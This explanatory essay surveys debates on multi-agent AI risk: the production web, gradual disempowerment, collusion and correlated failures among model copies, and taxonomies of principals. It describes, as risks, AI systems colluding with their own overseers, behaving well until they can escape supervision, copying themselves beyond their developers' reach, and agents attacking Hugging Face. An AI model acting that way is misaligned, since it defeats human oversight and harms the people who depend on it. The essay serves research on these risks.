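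Christiano asked for a concrete example of this cooperation. If American and Chinese companies both make widgets, an American company that gave its methods away would lose to one that sold them. Critch answered that two monopolies might charge each other less when both would benefit. That explains why companies trade, but not why they would cooperate better than the societies that own them do.

### Advisers that see disaster coming

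Christiano also argued that aligned systems could help people draft agreements, and could represent them in markets and democracies. People wouldn't need new institutions for this, because companies and governments could use the same systems. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, suggested that people could ask aligned systems to design other systems that cooperate better. She called for more research on whether this would work.

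Another researcher, Carl Shulman, applied the argument to governments. If aligned AI advisers told the leaders of the major powers that unregulated AI would kill everyone, including them, the leaders would have a strong reason to stop it. The major powers are few enough for bargaining to be feasible, and strong enough to accept some losses and still stay ahead of smaller rivals.

The example of the ten companies shows why a small group could be enough. If nine hold back and one refuses, the nine lose 1 each instead of 8. If only three hold back, those three lose 7 each, which is still less than 8. But each member could still gain 1 by leaving, so the group needs a way to enforce its agreement. It also needs the outsiders to remain few or weak. Shulman acknowledged that his argument could fail if AI let tiny companies or countries match the major powers before those powers could stop them.

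This argument is stronger for extinction than for high bread prices, which hurt only the customers. In the production web scenario, the owners die too, so accurate advice would give them a selfish reason to act.

However, sincere advice can still be wrong. Critch's post includes a "flash war", in which two countries threaten each other with automatic retaliation and a malfunction triggers it. Another participant in the discussion described a version with mostly faithful systems. Leaders give their systems control of military decisions because the systems are excellent at other tasks. The systems openly recommend automatic retaliation, which they honestly believe is safe, and the war then moves too fast for anyone to stop it. Shulman found this implausible because he expected systems powerful enough to be given such control to forecast the danger reasonably well.

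### Whether better alignment changes what companies release

Christiano's most direct argument for alignment research is that it can reduce how much performance companies give up to use aligned systems. A company that insists on aligned systems may have to accept slower or less capable ones, which gives an advantage to rivals that don't insist on alignment. Reducing the performance loss shrinks that advantage, so more of the systems in use will be aligned.

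Critch worries that alignment research hastens releases, because he thinks companies release a system once it is reliable enough for their own purposes. Earlier releases would leave less time to negotiate treaties. Christiano expects companies to weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed.

Suppose a company scores its system on reliability and speed. If it releases the system as soon as reliability reaches 5, alignment research leads to an earlier release but not a more reliable system. If it instead waits for the two scores to add up to 10, the same research might lead it to release a system that scores 7 for reliability and 3 for speed, instead of 5 for each. The public then gets a slower but more reliable system.

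Christiano saw a tension between Critch's view and the production web, where boards knowingly accept less alignment in return for speed. Critch answered that companies require enough reliability to protect their competitive position, which may be much less than humanity needs to survive. They did not pursue the question further, partly because much of the relevant information about companies' plans was confidential.

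### Rohin Shah's assessment

Rohin Shah, who summarized AI safety research in his *Alignment Newsletter*, found the production web a plausible way for things to go wrong. Comparing it with a similar story that Christiano published a week later, he argued, and Critch agreed, that both stories depend on poor coordination as well as poor alignment, and that neither would be very plausible if people fixed or greatly reduced either problem.

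This is a substantial concession to Christiano, because it means good enough alignment would make the production web unlikely. It is also a concession to Critch, because good enough coordination would do the same. Shah guessed that technical work on alignment would help more, but he didn't think the difference was very important.

Shah also questioned how separate the technical problems are. Critch wants researchers to prepare for future public demands, such as that AI systems be fair. Shah pointed out that developers would have to specify which behavior counts as fair, train the system to behave that way, and make sure it still does so in new situations. Alignment researchers already work on these tasks, but their methods wouldn't settle which definition of fairness competing groups should accept.

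### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Krueger and others, makes a broader version of Critch's argument. It argues that people could lose influence even if no AI system plans a takeover. Governments and economies serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems fill these roles, institutions can prosper while paying less attention to what people want. Elections might continue, but a government that no longer needed its citizens' labor would have less reason to listen to them. Companies that profit from automation could also use their wealth to influence laws and culture.

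Critics answered much as Christiano had, arguing that people would still formally control organizations and could have AI representatives look after their interests. In their view, a company that really served its shareholders would avoid leaving them dead or powerless. They also doubted that people with trustworthy advisers would fail to consult them about something so important.

This reply works best for people who own or control something. A worker with no shares could have a perfectly faithful representative and still have nothing to bargain with once companies stopped needing her labor. Kosoy had described a similar danger in 2020, in which each system obeys its user but a small minority controls the strongest systems and gains absolute power. Christiano asked why governments couldn't use the same systems to represent all their citizens. Governments could do this, but someone would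 have to compel them to.

*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, a June 2025 position paper by Florian Carichon and colleagues, challenges the assumption that a system will stay faithful to its user once it joins a group. It argues that alignment depends on the social setting, and that cooperating or competing with other agents can pull a system away from what its user wants. Developers would therefore have to test systems together as well as alone. Someone on Christiano's side could reply that a system that becomes unfaithful in a group was never properly aligned, but developers would still need group tests to find that out.

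### Possible, likely and preventable

The two sides often conflate three questions: whether such a failure is possible when every system is faithful, whether it is likely, and whether technical work done beforehand would prevent it.

The pricing example and the welfare bound for delegation games show that some failures are possible even with faithful systems. Christiano agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. But these examples involve lost profits, not deaths. To show that extinction is possible, Critch's side would need a story detailed enough for a reader to check every decision and find no unfaithful system. The production web story isn't that detailed. The flash war with sincere advisers comes closer, though it depends on the advisers making a terrible mistake.

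The likelihood of such a disaster is much harder to estimate. In the 2021 discussion, Critch put the chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century at 10% or more. He put the chance of a single system or group taking over the world at about 3% at most. Shulman thought that reasonably good one-to-one alignment would remove most of the total risk. These estimates are personal judgments, and recent incidents can't settle the disagreement. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not doing what OpenAI wanted, so the attack is poor evidence about what faithful systems would do.

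An experiment could test this more directly by giving rival groups of people assistants that had already proved faithful in separate tests. The groups would face a situation like the ten companies', with every assistant free to warn its users and to negotiate. If the groups still ended up near −8, and more often as competition became faster, that would support Critch. If they regularly reached agreements that held even when some groups refused to join, that would support Christiano. Small games would be weak evidence about nations, which can't always verify what their rivals are doing.

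Someone could accept that the danger is real and still doubt that technical research should come first. Shulman thought that aligned systems could do much of the research on cooperation once they were smart enough, and that the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, among the people developing AI. Christiano wanted to improve laws and institutions directly, and he didn't think that work would look much like computer science.

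Critch argues for starting early because legislators rarely require something that companies can call impossible. That excuse is more convincing when a solution is ten years away than when it is one year away, so researchers can make a requirement reasonable by publishing a working method in advance. A rule that governments adopted only after researchers had shown that companies could comply with it would support his argument. As a counterexample, an engineer who had worked on medical equipment pointed out that regulators already require detailed records and audits in that industry, and could require the same of AI developers without any new technology.

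Christiano's side would need to show that assistants can produce good solutions in time and that people can recognize bad ones. Researchers could test the second claim by giving people a coordination problem whose best solution is known, and assistants that sometimes propose flawed solutions. If people accepted the flawed proposals as readily as the good ones, Critch would be right to worry about leaving the work to future AI.

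## What counting people and systems shows and hides

Every delegation from people to AI systems falls into one of the four cases once someone has decided how to count the people and the systems. But it is easy to invent a classification that covers everything. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, point out that sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every risk, though nobody would learn anything from it. They consider a classification useful only if it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions.

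Counting people and systems reveals risks, mainly because people have to do it before they ask how to align anything. They have to say whose goals a system should serve and which machines it includes, and in doing so they often find that an argument holds only for one person and one machine. The off-switch result, for example, doesn't extend to a second person or machine.

Critch and Russell found a similar assumption in a 2015 classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which separates dangers that arise intentionally, by mistake or from a system's environment. The classification depends on a system's creators sharing a single intention. If several companies build systems for different purposes and the harm comes from all of them together, there may be no shared intention to examine. Russell himself made a comparable simplification in 2019, when he used one person and one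 machine as a model for the whole human race and all its machines. He and Critch now write that this model isn't enough.

The word "aligned" can hide the same assumption. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* quotes an interview in which Critch imagined a society of many people and many AI systems where some people quickly get rich while others quickly get poor. He asked himself whether the systems were aligned, and could only answer that "it's aligned for some of them".

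### Whether the parties want the same thing

Counting the parties doesn't show how their interests relate. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "vertical" coordination problems from "horizontal" ones. A vertical problem has a clear principal, such as the baker, whose wishes take priority over the machine's. A horizontal problem has several principals whose preferences all matter. Alignment research deals mainly with vertical problems, while cooperative AI, the field Dafoe and colleagues wanted to establish, deals mainly with horizontal ones.

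Multi/multi delegation usually contains both vertical and horizontal problems. If the pharmacist's van blocks the hospital's loading bay, his system may have disobeyed him, which is a vertical problem. Or he and the baker may never have agreed whose van goes first, which is a horizontal one. Counting people and systems puts both failures in the same case. However, the vertical/horizontal distinction has no obvious place for five vans that serve a single principal, the baker, but have to coordinate with one another. Counting the systems makes that a separate case.

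Dafoe and colleagues also sort situations by how far the parties' interests agree. Interests can be fully shared or fully opposed, but most situations are mixed. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the possible outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually gives two of the three a chance to cooperate, even if only against the other one.

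"Multi" covers any number from two up, so adding parties can greatly change a situation without changing its label. For example, the simulated markets with three patient sellers and with five were both multi/multi, but only the three sellers kept prices well above the competitive level.

Each classification also reveals a different gap in research. Critch and Krueger noticed that most safety agendas dealt with one person and one system. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to roughly count which kinds of games researchers cite. In machine-learning papers, about 10–15% of citations of multi-agent work were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers. Machine-learning researchers gave a lot of attention to a rare kind of situation, perhaps because two-player games of pure conflict are easier to solve.

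Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use the parties' interests to define three kinds of failure. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict happens when agents with different goals end up with an outcome that isn't Pareto-optimal. Collusion happens when agents cooperate in a setting where people want them to compete. All three can occur with one principal or with several:

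| | Miscoordination | Conflict | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single/multi | Two of the baker's vans block each other in a lane | Two vans that earn rewards separately fight over the same parcels | A program that should check the dispatcher's accounts helps to hide its mistakes |
| Multi/multi | Two owners' cars pull over to opposite sides for an ambulance | Two shops' vans jam the High Street | Two shops' pricing systems keep bread expensive |

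Hammond and colleagues tested the ambulance case with two language models that chose how a car should respond to an emergency vehicle. They trained one model on American rules, which tell drivers to move right, and the other on Indian rules, which tell them to move left. The trained pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is old, but each had learned the convention it was trained on and followed it. The trouble arose because the conventions clashed. This case is single/multi if one company owns both cars and multi/multi if two people own one each. Either way, the cars need a common rule, but only a single company could simply impose one.

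Knowing the kind of failure also helps with forecasting. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as systems become more capable, because in those cases the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome people want.

### Why a system fails its principal

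Classifying a baker's problem as single/single doesn't explain why her bread was late. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) uses principal-agent theory to explain how alignment problems arise. By his definition, one can arise when a person delegates a task to an AI system and either the system's formal objective differs from the person's true goal or one party has information the other lacks.

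LaCroix adds a third source of trouble, which is that several people may have a claim to be the principal. He calls the three the objectives, information and principals axes. Fixing one doesn't necessarily improve the others, although in practice they affect one another.

His main example is predictive policing, which has faults that a count of one police force and one program would not show. The police want to reduce crime, but nobody can observe all crime, so developers train the program on past arrests, which partly reflect where the police have patrolled. The program sends more officers to neighborhoods they already patrolled heavily, the officers make more arrests there, and those arrests seem to confirm the prediction. This is a fault on the objectives axis. The residents can't inspect the program, which is a fault on the information axis, and they had no say in its purpose, which is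 a fault on the principals axis.

Besides counting people and systems, Critch and Krueger's full table sorts research by comprehension, instruction and control. Better instruction would help with faulty objectives and better comprehension with missing information, but LaCroix's axes have no counterpart to control and no place for the number of AI systems. Two vans whose objectives exactly match the baker's, and whose workings she fully understands, can still block each other in a lane. LaCroix would have to describe this as a problem with the vans' combined objective or with the information each van has about the other, whereas counting the systems immediately shows that there is a second machine.

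The number of principals is a poor guide to how hard alignment is. LaCroix attributes part of the success of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, to its narrow, precisely stated goal and its limited set of principals. AlphaFold is a multi-principal case if the many scientists who use it are counted as principals, but nearly all of them want the same thing, an accurate shape. LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more varied people. He presents this as a claim about how the three axes interact, not as a measured result.

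### Who answers for harm and who bears it

A principal can also get exactly what she asked for and harm other people. Critch and Russell sort large-scale harms by who was accountable and what they intended. Their decision tree has five questions about the technology's creators:

1. Is one unified group, such as a company, primarily accountable? If not, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility.
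2. Did the creators expect a major impact? If not, the harm was bigger than expected, as when something leaks from a laboratory.
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, the result was worse than expected.
4. Did they intend harm? If not, they were willfully indifferent, like a company that accepts pollution as a side effect of profit.
5. Were they acting for a state? The answer separates criminal from state use of AI as a weapon.

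A terrorist whose AI system faithfully helps him plan an attack is a single/single case, just like the baker with her van. We can tell the two apart only by asking about intent. Critch and Krueger recognized this in ARCHES, where they use a similar tree alongside the count. The tree separates developers who fail to recognize a danger from those who release a system by accident and those who release it knowingly.

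The accountability tree groups together cases that counting people and systems would separate. Critch and Russell illustrate diffuse responsibility with both the 2010 flash crash and a fictional program that predicts people's behavior from public and purchasable data. In the story, employers use the program to predict whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and more of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the program too, so they suspect and arrest more unemployed people. The program then picks up the arrests from social media data and rates the same people as even greater risks.

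Nobody in particular is responsible for either harm, but the flash crash involved many trading programs, while the other harm involves many users of a single algorithm. Correcting that algorithm could help everyone it misjudges. The flash crash had no such single fix, because the damage came from how separate programs reacted to one another.

The count includes only people who delegate, so it leaves out the job applicants in the story, the residents of the High Street and the customers who pay more for bread. An employer that uses one screening program on a thousand applicants is still a single/single case. Critch compares the harm to people outside the count to air pollution, where each driver gets to work on time and everyone else shares the harm.

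Some people outside the count also influence what happens. Dafoe and colleagues report that self-driving cars that dealt well with one another struggled with assertive human drivers, even with small moves such as inching forward at an intersection. A person driving her own car is neither a principal nor an AI system, and neither is a town council that sets a congestion charge to keep all the vans moving. The council takes what Dafoe and colleagues call the planner perspective, because it tries to improve the result for a whole population, not just one member.

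Critch and Krueger don't list everyone a system affects because ARCHES is about human extinction, which would affect everybody. They therefore don't need to work out which outsiders a system has harmed. This reasoning works well for extinction, but it doesn't help with lost jobs or expensive bread, where some people gain at others' expense. Critch and Krueger nevertheless invite readers to apply their ideas to smaller harms.

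LaCroix makes the missing people easier to see by dividing human parties into "shareholders" and "stakeholders". Shareholders take part in creating, deploying, using or regulating a system, whether or not they own shares. Stakeholders are the people it affects. The terms are confusing beside ARCHES, which uses "stakeholder" to mean someone who delegates. The groups also overlap. For example, a shopper may use a store's chatbot and lose money because of its mistakes.

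### Principals with unequal power

The count gives every principal the same weight. A planner with three owners is a multi/single case whether they control it by equal votes or one owner controls it and the other two may only make requests. Even if we added the affected parties to the count, we wouldn't know whether anyone had to listen to them.

LaCroix attributes much of this inequality to unequal information. Developers know how they designed a system and what data they used. The people it affects often can't inspect it, challenge its decisions or influence its objective. This explanation supports audits and disclosure rules, which give affected people more of the developers' information. But information alone doesn't give them authority over the system. If the pharmacist could read the shared planner's code, he might learn why the baker always gets the early van and still be unable to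 change it. LaCroix's remedies go beyond information to include public consultation, representation for affected groups and democratic oversight.

Critch and Krueger argue that developers should prepare AI technology for oversight by ideologically, politically and ethnically diverse people and institutions. That would help only outsiders who have some way to get a say. A government can threaten regulation and a rich company can offer money, but the applicants the screening program rejects may be able to do neither.

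### One company, four answers

So far the number of people and systems has been clear. Now suppose a furniture company runs 3,000 copies of one AI model to answer customers' questions. The sales, delivery and refunds departments all write instructions for it. The deployment fits any of the four cases:

| People who delegate | AI systems | Case | A problem this count reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | The model | Single/single | The model gives discounts that the company didn't intend |
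| The company | 3,000 running copies | Single/multi | Two copies promise the last sofa to different customers |
| Three departments | The model | Multi/single | Sales wants to promise next-day delivery, but the delivery department can't manage it |
| The customers | 3,000 running copies | Multi/multi | Several customers' copies compete for the same delivery slot |

Critch and Krueger's rules exclude some of these answers, but not for every purpose. An institution counts as one stakeholder only if there is enough agreement within it. The three departments may agree completely that copies should be polite and disagree completely about delivery times. The company would then be one stakeholder on politeness and several on delivery times. It would be more accurate to count stakeholders separately for each decision, although Critch and Krueger's wording suggests a single answer for the whole institution.

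For the AI systems, operational separation favors counting each copy, because the copies run separately and each processes far more information internally than it sends to the others. The model is a set of stored numbers that does nothing until a copy runs. Still, an engineer can correct the discounts across all 3,000 copies by changing those numbers or the instructions once.

Another weakness of Critch and Krueger's test is that it measures how much machines communicate, not how much the communication matters. A message as short as "The last sofa is gone" could change what all 3,000 copies do next. The agents that attacked Hugging Face each posted an average of only about 60 messages and files to their shared board.

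The customers are harder to classify. A customer who asks a copy to trace her order is a principal, because she has delegated a small task. But the company's instructions outrank hers, and if the company has told the copy to discourage refunds, she is also an affected party because she bears the consequences.

### Copies that make the same mistake

Copies of a model can behave alike without communicating because they have the same weights. Hammond and colleagues note that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the huge cost of training a model over millions of copies. Large groups of near-identical systems are therefore likely to be common.

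Suppose the furniture company introduces a new refund rule, and each of the 3,000 copies has a 1% chance of misreading it. On average, 30 copies will misread it. If the copies make mistakes independently, the number will nearly always be between 14 and 46, and the staff can correct the mistakes by hand. If all the copies behave identically, there is a 99% chance that none misreads the rule and a 1% chance that all 3,000 do. The average is still 30, but the company now has to prepare for a rare, large failure rather than a small, predictable number of mistakes.

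Real copies would probably fall in between, because they see different conversations and their answers contain some randomness. A standard statistical formula gives the number of independent systems whose average error would vary as much as that of n copies: n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two copies' errors. With 3,000 copies and a correlation of only 0.1, this is about 10 independent systems.

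The right count depends on its purpose, so ten isn't the only correct number of systems. The company would still have to stop 3,000 copies to shut them all down, while only one company must pay for the mistaken refunds. Counting machines that operate separately is reasonable when planning a shutdown, but it can make a fleet look far more diverse than it is.

Similarity makes some tests easier, because a fault in one copy is a warning about all the others. But testing one copy won't show what happens when thousands act at once. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) argues that safety tests of single agents cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks of information between agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a warning that failures can be correlated even when every agent follows its own rules, and that collusion can extend to the systems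 overseeing the agents. If the furniture company used another copy of the same model to check refunds, the checker might misread the rule in the same way.

Copies of one model can also link rivals. If the baker and the grocer rent pricing agents from the same supplier, the count is two principals and two systems, even if both agents run on the same model. An update by the supplier could change both shops' prices overnight. Hammond and colleagues also suggest that systems derived from the same model may reason about one another more easily. That would help two cars avoid a collision and might help two sellers avoid a price war.

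### Systems that delegate to other systems

The supplier in this example is easy to overlook because the baker deals only with her own agent. Other people can be overlooked in the same way when one AI system passes work to another. Suppose the baker's assistant hires a refrigerated truck through another company's booking system, which the pharmacist's assistant also uses. The baker sees only that she has delegated to one assistant, but the booking system handles orders from two people, her and the pharmacist, who may want the same truck.

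In ARCHES, only people and institutions can be principals, so the assistant doesn't count as one when it gives orders to the booking system. Critch and Krueger consider what systems pass on to the systems they create, but treat it as a problem of keeping a purpose intact. In a footnote, they leave open whether system A, having built system B, brings about the outcome if B makes the Earth unsurvivable. They say any scientific claim about what a system will not bring about needs a definition that settles this.

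The number of people and the number of AI systems don't show who delegates to whom. Suppose every person delegates to at least one system and every system serves at least one person. Even if the systems never delegate to one another, two people and two systems can be connected in 7 ways, and three people and three systems in 265. In one of the 7 arrangements, each person has their own system. In another, both people give orders to both systems. Both arrangements are multi/multi, but they need different safeguards.

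A diagram with an arrow for each delegation would preserve this information. Dafoe and colleagues use such diagrams to show organizations with parties nested inside them. But whoever draws the diagram has to know where the arrows go, and the baker may not know which booking system her assistant uses.

Software can also change faster than a diagram of the people and systems involved. *Institutional AI* describes "identity fluidity" and the difficulty of attributing responsibility as open problems in preventing collusion between AI agents. For example, if a company deletes an agent that broke a rule and starts an identical one under a new name, an inspector may not be able to tell whether the agent that broke the rule has really been removed.

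### People as the seat of agency

Critch and Krueger chose to treat people as "the primary seat of agency" rather than let machines be principals, partly to avoid assuming that machines have a point of view. The choice also draws attention to people's responsibility for the systems they delegate to. Critch and Krueger suggest remembering the order of the labels by the idea that humans come before AI in both history and importance.

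The first reason is sound for arguments that don't need to mention goals. A system that copies itself too quickly for anyone to stop could be dangerous whether or not it has goals. But leaving out goals makes some dangers harder to describe. If a system behaves well until it can escape supervision, engineers need to know what it is pursuing to predict what it will do next, and they can't learn that from a count of one person and one system.

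LaCroix makes a stronger claim, that artificial agents have no values of their own and only carry out objectives that people designed. He places the problem of inner alignment, in which a system may have learned a goal that nobody chose, on the information axis. Missing information is only part of that problem. If the developers of the maze system discovered that it was heading for red objects instead of doors, the system would still head for red objects. Tracing its goal back to human decisions about training might help establish who was at fault, but the developers would still have to change the goal.

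A group may also pursue a goal that none of its members pursues alone. Hammond and colleagues call this emergent agency and list it among the risk factors for groups of AI systems. They worry that harmless parts could combine into a whole with different goals or abilities. If that happened, engineers might predict the group's behavior better by treating it as an agent, even though people remained responsible for building it. Critch and Krueger's definition of an AI system can include such a group, but their count does not show the group's goals.

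The second reason is to keep responsibility with people, so that a company can't escape blame for an attack by saying that its agents decided on it themselves. However, this doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among the people involved. In the flash crash, each firm could answer for its own trading program, but no firm was solely accountable for the crash. If an assistant and a booking system from different companies together cause an accident, "people are responsible" could mean either developer, the baker or all of them.

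People may also remain principals in name after they have lost the ability to choose. Critch and Russell compare the danger of depending on AI to that faced by ants that feed on acacia trees, eventually lose the ability to digest other food, and end up protecting the trees. If people relied on AI systems for food and water, they might keep "delegating" because they would otherwise starve.

Some machines have no principal. Critch and Krueger observe that the internet has no owner and would be hard to shut down by legitimate means. Similarly, if an AI system copied itself onto computers beyond its developer's reach, there might be nobody able to give it a task or take one back. The four cases all begin with at least one person delegating, so none describes a system after people have lost control of it.
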